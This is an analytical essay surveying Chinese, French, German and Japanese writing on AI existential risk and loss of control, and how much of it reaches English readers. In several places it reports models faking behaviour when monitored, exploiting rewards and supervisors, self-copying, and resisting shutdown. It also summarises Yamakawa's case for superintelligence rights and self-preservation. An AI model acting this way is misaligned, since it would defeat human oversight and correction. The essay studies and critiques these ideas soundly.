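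In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might threaten human survival. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), a digest on the journal's website, includes the warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during a 智能爆发. The term could mean an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's 1965 name for runaway self-improvement, but that is more often translated as 智能爆炸. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative.

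The warning takes up only part of one paragraph, while the digest gives a whole paragraph to inequality. It cites World Bank figures that put 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital in a few developed countries. *Qiushi* did not call for slower development.

### What Chinese and American leaders have said

Wasil and Durgin compared public statements on extreme AI risks by experts and officials in China and the United States. They began by searching in simplified Chinese for 通用人工智能 (AGI) and used the results to find other terms, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They prioritized government officials and senior academics who might advise them. When a statement had no English translation, Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated it. For the United States, they used a similar procedure but focused on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

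They found that people in both countries had warned about intelligence explosions and about AI that escapes human control. Scientists at Peking University, for example, wrote that the "default result" of an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic. This closely echoes Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" The main difference they noticed was that Chinese sources also treated politically unacceptable content as a safety problem. In one 2024 document, TC260 told companies to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

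The study is good evidence that prominent Chinese people have expressed these fears but weak evidence of how common the fears are. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they would have left out people who dismissed those risks. They say their search was neither systematic nor comprehensive.

The two sets of quotations are also hard to compare. Three of the seven Chinese quotations on safety come from the same TC260 document, and the other four are from scientists. Of the five American ones, three are from members of Congress, and one is from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian testifying to the Senate. The authors searched American politics more directly, which could make American politicians seem more worried than Chinese ones.

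### Does the Chinese debate follow the Western one?

Much Chinese writing on loss of control relies on Western thinkers and events. 钟's (2026) article *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on *Qiushi*'s website after the attack on Hugging Face, explains the danger with Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips. It cites only one Chinese person, Xi Jinping, alongside Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent; Elon Musk, who agrees that the danger is real; and Yann LeCun, who thinks that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines.

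A column on the finance site Sina borrows even more. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Existential risk and frontier AI research"; 余, 2026) takes its definition of existential risk from the Future of Humanity Institute and its forecasts from "Situational Awareness". The columnist presents the definition's source as the institute's latest research, although the institute had closed more than two years earlier.

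Chinese safety researchers also take Western organisations as models. At an event described in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, speakers said they hoped to match two research hubs, Constellation in California and LISA in London. One large Chinese technology company had an AI agent write a daily report on the American debate about AI safety. No American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's leading university. Evidence from the visit supports both sides of the dispute, since Chinese researchers could be following the Western debate closely while English readers overlooked their contributions to it.

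Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, makes the strongest case that China has a debate of its own. Writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee argues that Americans weigh safety against speed, while Chinese officials weigh speed against control, mainly the Party's control over information, data and social order. Lee's clearest evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that lists six kinds of AI risk. Chen put political security first and gave the example of a convincing fake video of a senior leader that could set off unrest. Economic planners favour speed and want the use of AI agents and similar products to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

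A security minister in any country would probably put political security first, so Chen's essay is weak evidence about what Chinese scientists or philosophers worry about. Lee mentions a smaller Chinese community, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere, that is concerned with frontier risks but appears to have much less power than the security and industry ministries. That community is the part of the Chinese debate closest to the Western one, so the part most independent of the Western debate is mostly about something other than loss of control.

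According to *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times, doomsday warnings about AI seem remote and Western to many people in China, and Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug and shutting down the internet. English speakers have long raised the same objection, and the usual reply is that a capable system would try to prevent a shutdown. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering". *Qiushi* published its warning two months later, so the Party could reject a slowdown while accepting that the danger might be real.

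Foreign evidence can also support a local argument. *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What kind of AGI do we need?"), a *Guangming Daily* article by Fan Yaolin (范 2026), argues that guardrails added to a finished model cannot be relied on. Fan, who works at a research centre of the industry ministry, points out that models can fake their behaviour when they detect monitoring, and that a model that learns to exploit its reward may go on to exploit its supervisors. Anthropic had published studies of both problems in English. Fan's example of a better approach is a set of new Chinese guidelines for online advertising, which trace a whole transaction, from seeing an advert to clicking on it and buying, instead of checking each advert separately. He wants AI agents to leave the same kind of trail. There are many proposals in English for tracing what agents do, but few English-language readers would know about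 the advertising guidelines.

Chinese authors mostly explain the risks of AI using evidence and arguments that already exist in English. Their proposals for what governments should do more often start from Chinese institutions and politics, as those of Zhao, Zhou Hui and Fan do. People who read only English therefore probably miss few new accounts of loss of control, but they probably miss a fair number of proposals for preventing it.

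A concern that starts abroad can also become a local one. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) compares AI safety with climate change, which Chinese policymakers took up in earnest only after a turning point in the late 2000s. Chan thinks they will need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. If they do, the idea's foreign origin will matter much less than how they act on it.

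### What censorship and official position hide

Published Chinese texts don't fully show what their authors think. According to Logogram, experts probably avoid contradicting the Party and sometimes repeat a message whether or not they believe it. They have more freedom where the leadership has not yet settled on a view. Many of the remarks by Huang, Zhang and others come from speeches that were given in Chinese to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so they are unlikely to be a show for foreigners.

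*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a rare visible example of self-censorship, a September 2026 blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu. Liu described two possible futures with advanced AI, one of communism with much higher living standards and one in which a few technology companies controlled most resources. He broke off his description of the communist future because he was worried about the censors, but he complained freely that he had to join a "cruel arms race" because other companies would build the same models anyway. The post went viral. In this case, political theory seems to have been a more sensitive subject than the dangers of AI.

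Official wording also makes it hard to count independent opinions. The July article on *Qiushi*'s website and Framework 3.0 contain the same sentence, almost 60 characters long, about building systems of law, monitoring, warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. The sentence probably comes from Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, given a week before the article appeared. A search for "human control" would count the two texts as separate sources, although they show only that official writers were following the same official position.

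A text in Chinese may not have been written originally for Chinese readers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in September 2026 that China and the United States were starting to agree on the importance of AI safety. *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US should advance AI safety together") (肖, 2026) is a Chinese translation of an article she wrote for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*. A reader could easily mistake it for evidence of what Chinese experts tell Chinese readers.

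A comparison with Chinese authors outside the censors' reach would help show whether censorship explains the scepticism in China. The science writer Fang Zhouzi lives in the United States and publishes in Chinese on Substack. Fang (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How dangerous is AI, really?"), dismisses extinction by superintelligence as science fiction but thinks that self-improving AI could get out of control and cause a disaster. His view is fairly close to CAICT's, which suggests that censorship does not explain all the scepticism, though he is only one person.

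Calls to pause AI development are harder to interpret. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but later said that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He may have changed his mind, or he may have changed what he said in public because the state's first priority was development. The number of public calls for a pause is therefore a poor guide to how many Chinese researchers want one.

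The risk that a government could use AI to stay in power permanently is probably the hardest subject for Chinese authors to write about. In English, the economist Bryan Caplan described a stable worldwide totalitarian state as a catastrophic risk in 2008, and Lee asks "whose control?" Xi means when he calls for human control of AI. A scholar in Beijing with an original answer could hardly publish it there in Chinese, so there would be no text to translate.

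## AI risk in French and German writing

French and German authors face no censorship like China's, and most researchers among them can write in English when they want foreign readers. In 2019, for example, Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi sought comments on their French book about AI safety before it came out. The two researchers at EPFL, a technical university in French-speaking Switzerland, posted a summary of each chapter on the Effective Altruism Forum, an English-language site with many readers interested in AI safety. They planned to call the book "AI kills". Commenters found this title sensationalist, so the pair changed it to *Le fabuleux chantier pour rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique* ("The fabulous endeavour to make AI robustly beneficial").

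### Recommendation algorithms as a safety problem

El Mhamdi and Hoang judge AI systems by how much they influence people. They thought the most powerful systems of 2019 by that standard were probably the recommendation algorithms of YouTube and Facebook. People watched over a billion hours of YouTube a day, and 70 per cent of views came from recommendations. An algorithm built to hold attention can have harmful side effects. They argue that AI already kills in this way, by spreading anti-vaccine claims and, in Myanmar, hatred of minorities.

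The argument does not require a machine to be conscious or more intelligent than people. The authors take human-level AI seriously, but say that readers who don't can still accept their case. Much of their theory comes from English-language work on alignment, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They also favour Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

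Their chapter on control is less conventional. They point out that stopping YouTube's algorithm would probably require convincing much of the company's board. They also argue that an off switch can be dangerous, because a drunk or blackmailed engineer, or a hacker, could use it. This is a good objection to a switch that one person can operate, but it is weaker if several people must agree to use the switch.

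The claim about deaths is the hardest part to prove, since people also spread rumours without an algorithm's help. On the forum, Hoang, posting as len.hoang.lnh, cites an experiment in which Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from users for a week, and the tone of the users' own posts changed. But the change was only about one word in a thousand, and the experiment measured what people wrote rather than what they believed or did.

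Hoang also argued that recommendation algorithms were the most sophisticated maximising systems, with more money and computing power behind them than the language model GPT-3. That comparison is out of date, but the reasoning now applies to chatbots, which also advise huge numbers of people.

Versions of the book's main claim had appeared in English before the book was published. Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon proposed aligning recommendation systems as a cause on the same forum in May 2019, and Stuart Russell made a similar point about social media in *Human Compatible* that October. The authors planned an English edition, which Hoang, El Mhamdi and Faucon describe as pending in *Welcome to the Robustly Beneficial Wiki*, but it does not seem to have appeared. English readers could find the argument in the forum summary, EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*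 (2019) or Hoang's 2020 talk *The fabulous endeavor*.

### How Tournesol scores videos

Hoang and El Mhamdi also helped create Tournesol ("sunflower"), a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos. In *Tournesol*, Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody should trust an algorithm trained on data that anyone can manipulate. They therefore want a large, secure collection of human judgements about what algorithms should recommend.

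A volunteer picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one they think more people should see. They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as reliability, clarity and whether a video encourages better habits. The developers chose comparisons over ratings because strict and generous reviewers use rating scales differently.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) explains how the software turns the answers into scores. The software first decides how much to trust each account, to limit the damage from fake ones. People who confirm an email address at an organisation such as the World Health Organization get full trust, which is worth one vote. Others need someone to vouch for them. If a fully trusted user vouches for *n* people, each receives 0.8/(5 + *n*) of a vote. A single friend would get 0.13 of a vote, while 1,000 fake accounts would get about 0.8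 of a vote between them. Even if those accounts vouch for others, one user's vouches can add at most four times that user's own trust to the system.

Accounts without enough trust still have a little influence. If 30 fully trusted users have publicly compared a video, the total extra weight given to less trusted users cannot exceed 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 votes. Private comparisons count half as much as public ones, because outsiders cannot check them.

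The software then works out how much better each user thinks one video is than another. For someone who has compared only two videos, the gap *d* between their scores satisfies this equation, where *r* is how far the slider moved from the middle, on a scale of 0 to 10:

coth *d* − 1/*d* + 0.01*d* = *r*/10

Moving the slider by 2, 5 or 10 gives a gap of about 0.6, 1.7 or 10. Because an extreme answer counts for much more than a moderate one, it matters that later steps put users on a common scale and limit each person's influence.

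When the software combines users' scores, it sets the video's score at roughly the level that users with four-fifths of the voting weight would place it above. A video that half the users love and half hate therefore scores badly. In this step, one fully trusted user can move the final score by at most about 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100.

By September 2024, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos, or about 11 per video. The volunteers are unlikely to be typical viewers. Hoang expected the audience of his YouTube science channel to be the core readership of his book, and many Tournesol users probably came from there too. They mostly compare good videos, so the developers assume that only 15 per cent of rated videos are worse than a randomly chosen one.

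Hoang and colleagues tested the software's resistance to manipulation on simulated users. They did not survey real users, although several active ones told them the new scoring was an improvement. The project is good evidence that volunteers can build such a ranking, but it does not show what would happen if YouTube used it. Viewers can see the recommendations through Tournesol's browser extension, which its developers updated in May 2026.

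Both papers are in English, and the main ideas had English counterparts. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI agents by asking people to compare short video clips of their behaviour, and Twitter later let users vote on notes that correct misleading posts. A similar proposal has reached French policymakers in French. Alombert's 2024 note for France's national digital council, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, argues that the state should limit the power of platforms before it tries to control how citizens use them.

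### Ganascia and the myth of the singularity

In *Le mythe de la singularité*, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2017), a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, criticises those who predict a singularity, the moment when machines outgrow human intelligence and control. He regards the singularity as a myth presented in scientific language.

*Intelligence artificielle* (2018), an essay in the United Nations magazine *Le Courrier de l'UNESCO*, briefly argues that machines pose no existential risk because they have no will of their own and remain bound to goals that people set. It calls them autonomous only in a technical sense, because a chain of physical causes leads from the information they take in to the decision they make.

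Hoang and El Mhamdi could accept all of Ganascia's argument except its conclusion. YouTube's algorithm has no will, but they think it does harm by pursuing the goal people gave it. The English-language case for existential risk also rests mostly on badly chosen goals. Ganascia admits that machines sometimes mislead people while operating. His argument is a good answer to films about robots that come to hate their makers, but it does not show that people can always set the right goal or correct a wrong one in time.

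His other main criticism concerns the motives of technology leaders who warn about AI while building it. He compares them to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires. Leroux and Larivée (2025), two researchers in Montreal, take up the phrase in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*. They add criticisms based on the philosophy of science and point out that believers keep changing the predicted date of the singularity. The novelist Vernor Vinge, for example, first predicted it for 2023 and later said he would be surprised if it had not happened by 2030.

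Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a 2019 book for Yoshua Bengio's view that a two-year-old child easily outperforms neural networks, but by 2025 Bengio was leading an international report that treats loss of control as a serious possibility. They also argue, correctly, that chips cannot keep shrinking for ever. But AI has improved through better algorithms and larger numbers of chips too, so a limit on shrinking would not prove that AI will stop improving.

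French authors have continued to attack the motives of people who warn about AI. Prévost (2024), in *Les prophètes de l'IA*, argues that AI start-ups sell investors the end of the world. *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026), an article in the trade union magazine NVO, says that fear of extinction helps technology companies steer democratic debate and influence regulation. It also says that research has repeatedly refuted the idea of an AI powerful enough to endanger humanity. That claim is too strong, since researchers still disagree about it. A company may well profit from a true warning, and the argument about motives hardly explains why academics such as Bengio issue the same warnings.

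The French debate includes Americans. In October 2026 the newspaper *Libération* interviewed Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who moved from Berkeley to a French research institute. Cerf (2026) reports in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that he called superintelligence a science-fiction term and complained that many of the young people who discuss it at AI companies are not really engineers. That may be true of the people he has met, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. An English translation is available.

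Not all French commentators are sceptics. In *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, a November 2026 interview, the essayist Laurent Alexandre predicts that AI will be more intelligent than almost all humans in 2027. He wants people to forbid AI from improving itself without control or making decisions without their permission. Chinese and Western scientists had published a similar rule on self-improvement in English in 2024.

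Ganascia's book seems never to have been published in English, but UNESCO published his 2018 essay in English. The Kazakh news site Kazinform reprints the essay's opening as *Artificial intelligence*. By 2017, the American computer scientist Rodney Brooks and others had made similar criticisms in English of predictions about superintelligence. The charge that companies use fear of AI to promote themselves became common in English only around 2023, so French readers encountered it earlier.

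### French safety research with English titles

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit founded in 2024, takes seriously the danger that Ganascia dismisses. In September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society and Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed the call, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. Possible examples included copying itself without human control and commanding nuclear weapons.

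CeSIA's technical work is also in English. Its BELLS project tests whether tools meant to catch dangerous inputs and outputs of language models work. The centre's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had already become known to English-speaking researchers through a 2023 LessWrong post criticising the usual arguments for interpretability research. Someone who read only English would therefore miss little of CeSIA's research, but might miss what its staff tell French officials and journalists.

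Other French authors present safety as a chance for French industry. *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*, a note from the think tank Institut Montaigne, calls safe and trustworthy AI "an opportunity for France" and a necessity for Europe. British and American governments have made similar economic arguments in English, but English readers would have to consult the French note for its recommendations on what France should fund.

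French books for the general public can be slow to appear. In October 2025, the philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi were revising a French chapter on very powerful AI and autonomous robots for a book due a year later. In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2026) compare AI's sudden arrival in public awareness to a summer storm. Khamassi had published a technical paper in English in 2024 on aligning language models with human values.

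### Jonas's rule about predictions of doom

The best-known German argument for caution about technology is *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979) by Hans Jonas, a German-Jewish philosopher who had fled the Nazis and settled in New York. He had written mostly in English for decades. In the preface he explains that he returned to German because writing in English still took him two or three times as long, and at his age he did not want to lose the time.

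Jonas argues that when the stakes are high enough, people should give predictions of doom more weight than predictions of success. He gives several reasons. Modern technology makes large changes quickly, while evolution makes small ones and can survive its mistakes. People control the first steps of a new technology, but later steps gain momentum and become hard to stop. Finally, nobody could replace humanity if it were lost.

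He adds that people may gamble with their own interests, and sometimes with other people's, but must never stake the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. Under this rule, they may take an extreme risk to prevent an even greater evil, but not to make a good life better.

Suppose an AI company wants to let a model design its successor without human approval. The company expects the new model to cure several diseases ten years early. Some outside experts put the chance of a permanent loss of control at 1 per cent, and others say it is zero. These numbers are invented.

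Someone who compared expected benefits and harms, and accepted the 1 per cent, would go ahead if the loss of control were less than 99 times as bad as the cures were good. Jonas would reason differently:

1. Permanent loss of control would threaten humanity as a whole, so the rule applies. It would not apply to a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.
2. The danger has to be a real possibility, supported by what people know about the technology.
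3. The gamble would bring an improvement rather than prevent a greater catastrophe, so the exception does not apply.

If the experts' fear passes the second step, the company must not go ahead. The answer would be the same if the chance were 1 in 10,000. It could still run experiments whose failure it could contain.

Ganascia would reject the second step of the argument, because he thinks the danger is science fiction. Jonas does not explain precisely how plausible a prediction has to be for his rule to apply, so the rule cannot settle that dispute. If the threshold is too low, people could use any frightening story to block any technology.

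The rule is also hard to apply when there are two predictions of doom. The company might reply that a more reckless rival will build the same system next year unless the company builds it first. Jonas's exception for preventing a greater evil could then apply, and the company would have to compare probabilities after all. It would first need to show that no safer option, such as an agreement with the rival, existed. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strict precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that there are risks on every side.

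Like Ganascia, Jonas thought that machines have no purposes of their own, and he argued this in a 1953 critique of cybernetics, written in English. But he did not share Ganascia's confidence that machines are safe. He saw the danger in what people do with technology and how hard they find it to stop.

*The Imperative of Responsibility*, the English version that Jonas prepared with David Herr, came out in 1984, before Nick Bostrom wrote about existential risk. Bostrom's 2002 rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, is a close English counterpart. But it requires comparing probabilities, so someone could follow it and still let the company go ahead if stopping looked more dangerous.

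Jonas's ideas also reached English by way of French. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy built on them in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), where he asks why people fail to act on disasters they know are coming. He suggests that people should treat a catastrophe as their fate so that they will work to avoid it. The English translation appeared about 20 years later.

### Technology assessment

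Technology assessment (*Technikfolgenabschätzung*) studies the likely effects of a technology early enough for politicians to change course. The idea came from the United States, where Congress founded an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but closed it in 1995. The German parliament has had its own office since 1990, run by a research institute in Karlsruhe. Americans who want to study a long-running example may therefore have to read reports in German.

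Researchers in this tradition usually compare several possible futures and examine the assumptions behind each. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply that approach to existential risk from AI, including assumptions about whether people could control AI systems. They also trace the idea into politics, citing a speech to the European Parliament that echoed an American group's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". The three have worked at the Karlsruhe institute, but they published the review in an English-language journal.

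Someone using this method would ask why the company cannot wait, who would lose if it waited, and which later decisions would be hard to reverse, as well as how likely its model is to escape. English-speaking researchers ask similar questions about AI governance, but few English-speaking countries have had an institution that puts such questions to parliament for so long.

### The Ethics Council's test of authorship

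The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises parliament and the government, published *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine") in March 2023. The council asks whether handing a task to a machine expands or reduces human *Autorschaft* ("authorship"), meaning people's ability to act on their own reasons and take responsibility for what they do. It examines medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

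A good case for the test is a youth welfare office that uses software to estimate which children are in danger. The software could expand a social worker's authorship if it showed her a pattern in the files and left her more time to visit families. It could reduce it if she had to justify every disagreement with the score and gradually stopped disagreeing. The parents might lose influence either way, so the answer depends on whose authorship is considered.

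The effects of using AI can also change over time. A doctor who lets software read scans may make better decisions this year but within five years lose the skill to notice the software's mistakes. The council warns about this loss of skill and about dependence on machines. It does not regard AI systems as persons or as capable of responsibility, so it expects people to remain responsible for the results.

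The test is more useful for a slow loss of control than a sudden one, because in a sudden loss it would be too late to act by the time authorship had clearly shrunk. In a slow loss, each engineer at an AI company might become more productive by handing more work to AI agents, while the engineers together lost the ability to understand what the agents had built. The test would detect this only if someone applied it to the whole company rather than to each task.

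Similar worries appeared in English both before and after the council's report. Joseph Weizenbaum, a Berlin-born American computer scientist, warned in 1976 against handing decisions that need human judgement to computers. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika described "enfeeblement", the loss of human abilities through reliance on AI, in 2022, and a group led by Jan Kulveit published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The council also published a summary and recommendations in English. The report's examples from German schools and offices are harder to find elsewhere.

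### German writing on loss of control in 2025 and 2026

Germans who worry about loss of control often write in English. Daniel Privitera, who founded the KIRA Center in Berlin, was a lead writer of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*. Karl von Wendt, who writes German thrillers about uncontrollable AI under the name Karl Olsberg, has argued in English on LessWrong that people should not build such systems.

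German-language books more often treat AI as a political danger. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial intelligence and the new fascism", 2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff links the AI industry and its visions of the future to authoritarian politics. In this view, people risk losing democratic control over companies and governments. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a related argument in English in 2024 about the ideologies behind the race to build human-level AI. Readers without German can follow Mühlhoff's general approach in his English book on the ethics of AI, also published in 2025.

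Recent German authors who write about loss of control seem to lose fewer English readers than the older German tradition does. English-language AI safety authors rarely seem to cite Jonas or the Ethics Council, although both are at least partly available in English. Torres discusses Jonas in *Human Extinction* (2023), but as a historian and critic of the field. Translation is probably not the main obstacle here, because authors who learned the field from Bostrom and Yudkowsky may have no reason to look for Jonas.

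| Idea | Original | English version | English counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms are a safety problem | French, 2019 | Authors' summary, 2019; no full edition found | Vendrov and Nixon, 2019 |
| Volunteers compare videos to guide algorithms | English, 2021 | The original | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
| The singularity is a myth | French, 2017 | Short essay, 2018 | Brooks, 2017 |
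| Predictions of doom deserve more weight | German, 1979 | Full translation, 1984 | Bostrom, 2002, in part |
| Assess a technology before it is hard to change | English, by 1972 | The original | The American office, 1972 |
| Ask whether delegation reduces human authorship | German, 2023 | Summary and recommendations | Weizenbaum, 1976, in part |

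## AI risk in Japanese, Korean, Spanish and Russian writing

In 2017 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), an association of AI researchers, adopted ethical guidelines with nine articles. The first eight cover the duties of JSAI members, such as obeying the law, protecting privacy and avoiding false claims. Article 9 applies to AI itself. In the Japanese text, an AI must be able to follow the guidelines as JSAI members do if it is to become a member of society, or something close to one.

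### A code for researchers and their machines

Matsuo (2017), who chaired the society's ethics committee, compared Article 9 to Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He thought the article would make sense in Japan, where the cartoons *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* had made it easy to imagine AI as a member of society. The committee wanted the article to start a discussion and had no immediate plan to check research against the guidelines. According to the committee's 2016 slides, members also wanted a code because they feared that someone outside the field would otherwise issue "three laws of AI" without much thought.

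Article 5 asks researchers to pay attention to safety and controllability, and Article 7 requires them to warn society about potential dangers. Applying these rules to an AI has odd results. Article 8, for example, asks members to keep improving their own abilities. An AI that took this literally would try to improve itself, which the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted to forbid unless humans approved it. Matsuo asks what it would mean for an AI to comply but leaves the question open.

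Translations of the guidelines appeared quickly. Matsuo's explanation in English is dated 28 February 2017, and the file name of the Korean translation suggests that it was ready by 3 March. The Japanese preamble says that the field aims to create AI with human-like intelligence. The Korean version keeps "human-like", but the English version, *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), leaves it out. English readers therefore miss a hint about why the society thought an AI might one day join a community of people.

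Article 9 had English counterparts in Asimov's stories and in *Moral Machines* (2008), in which Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discuss how to build machines that make ethical decisions. It was more unusual for a professional society to hold AI to the same code as its own members. English readers could learn about this almost at once, but JSAI's detailed report on a public debate held that May about the committee's work was in Japanese.

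### Yamakawa's "mutual alignment"

Hiroshi Yamakawa, a University of Tokyo researcher and former chief editor of JSAI, thinks people should prepare to live with AI they cannot control. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity", 2024), he argues that alignment research is limited because it treats superintelligence as a tool. A superintelligence might try to preserve itself and react to its situation with something like pain. He concludes that people should recognise it as a new species with its own dignity and rights. The two sides would then adjust to each other, which he calls "mutual alignment" (相互アライメント).

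Yamakawa wants an AI modelled on the human brain to mediate between people and other AI systems. It could explain human behaviour to those systems, explain their decisions to people, and argue for humanity's survival. Researchers could compare its computations with brain activity, which might help them tell whether it felt pain or empathy. Yamakawa also describes brain-like superintelligence as humanity's descendant and successor, which many people who worry about extinction would consider a defeat.

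His moral argument and his safety argument need different evidence, because an AI could be dangerous whether or not it suffers. Granting an AI rights would make people safer only if it then had a reason to treat them well.

The practical plan has four parts, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025), an account of a Tokyo event:

- AI systems develop ethical rules of their own that favour humanity.
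- An "immune system" of AIs watches for rogue AIs and controls them.
- People and AIs agree on a treaty for their joint defence.
- Decentralised human groups that AIs trust help to manage a shift from human-led to AI-led government.

Someone at the event asked what people could offer AIs in return. Yamakawa suggested that AIs could learn from the robustness biological societies have developed over long periods. This is a weak reason for an AI to cooperate, because it could study those societies without sharing power with them. The immune system also needs enough reliable AIs to control the others, so the problem of making AI reliable remains.

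A reader of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), Yamakawa's short public statement of the idea, objected that equal coexistence with superintelligence would require solving alignment or control first. Another replied that the manifesto was compatible with more work on both, and that it was worth looking for ways to keep some of what people value if control failed. The proposal is more convincing as such a fallback than as a replacement for alignment.

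### How much of it reached English

Yamakawa published his ideas in English within months of his 2024 Japanese paper, posting *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* on LessWrong in June. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), a report in a JSAI series, divides the proposed field into analysing superintelligence, guiding it and enhancing humans. Few English readers took up the idea. The LessWrong post received a score of 6 and one comment, in which Okamoto announced a workshop at an American AI conference.

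Closely similar arguments have since appeared in English. In a 2024 paper, the American legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that AI systems with rights to own property and make contracts would have more to lose from conflict with people. Their mechanism is clearer than Yamakawa's because it gives an AI a specific reason to avoid conflict. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), from a group led by Zeng Yi in Beijing, also asks people to change their values as AI develops. *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (Degroot, 2026) argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs. Writing in Chinese, Xia Yonghong of Beijing Normal University similarly proposes "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and recognition, as an alternative to value alignment.

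### The AI Alignment Network

The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit, tries to build up alignment and safety research in Japan. Its chair, Takahashi, wrote in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024) that long-term risks had received relatively little attention there and that few Japanese researchers worked on alignment. The network had about 100 active volunteers on its Slack workspace and was about to launch what he described as the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Before then, anyone in Japan who wanted such a course would have had to take it in another language, most likely English.

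ALIGN's study groups covered subjects familiar from the English-language field, such as interpretability and "guaranteed safe" AI. Takahashi also wanted to broaden alignment from the behaviour of a single model to how people and many AI systems could form a harmonious society. Yamakawa is one of ALIGN's directors, and his Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter has been part of the network since January 2026. The chapter's council has 13 other members, including AI researchers, entrepreneurs and philosophers. Not everyone in ALIGN necessarily shares the chapter's aims.

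The language barrier can also slow people who want to join the English discussion. Kadoi, who had asked a question on LessWrong about AI safety in Japan, apologised for replying late and said the reply had been translated with DeepL. Kadoi reported that Japan now had AI safety organisations in industry, government and academia, including ALIGN.

### Other Japanese views of AI

Yasuo Deguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto University, agrees that people should not treat AI as a slave, but he gives today's systems much weaker rights than Yamakawa would give a superintelligence. In *人とAIのあるべき関係* ("The proper relationship between people and AI"), a set of slides on a government ministry's website, he argues that nobody acts alone. Riding a bicycle requires the bicycle, its makers, the road and even gravity, so the one who acts is always a "we", and nobody can fully control the others needed for an action.

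All members of this "we", including stones and AI, have some rights, but people are closer to the centre because they can act morally. Today's AI has only the minimum, a right not to be thrown away without a special reason. As punishment, people may switch off or destroy an AI that tries to enslave them. In his "fellowship model", people can make decisions with AI but must always keep the final say. This requirement would be hard to combine with the AI-led government in Yamakawa's last stage.

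Deguchi's claim that full control is impossible applies to bicycles as much as to AI, so it does not show how much control is enough. His argument for people and AI working together is more practical. In *AI時代に人間は不要か* ("Are humans unnecessary in the age of AI?"), a talk from April 2026, he compares them to two instruments that measure the speed of light in different ways. Each has a different bias, and comparing their measurements can reveal errors that neither would show alone.

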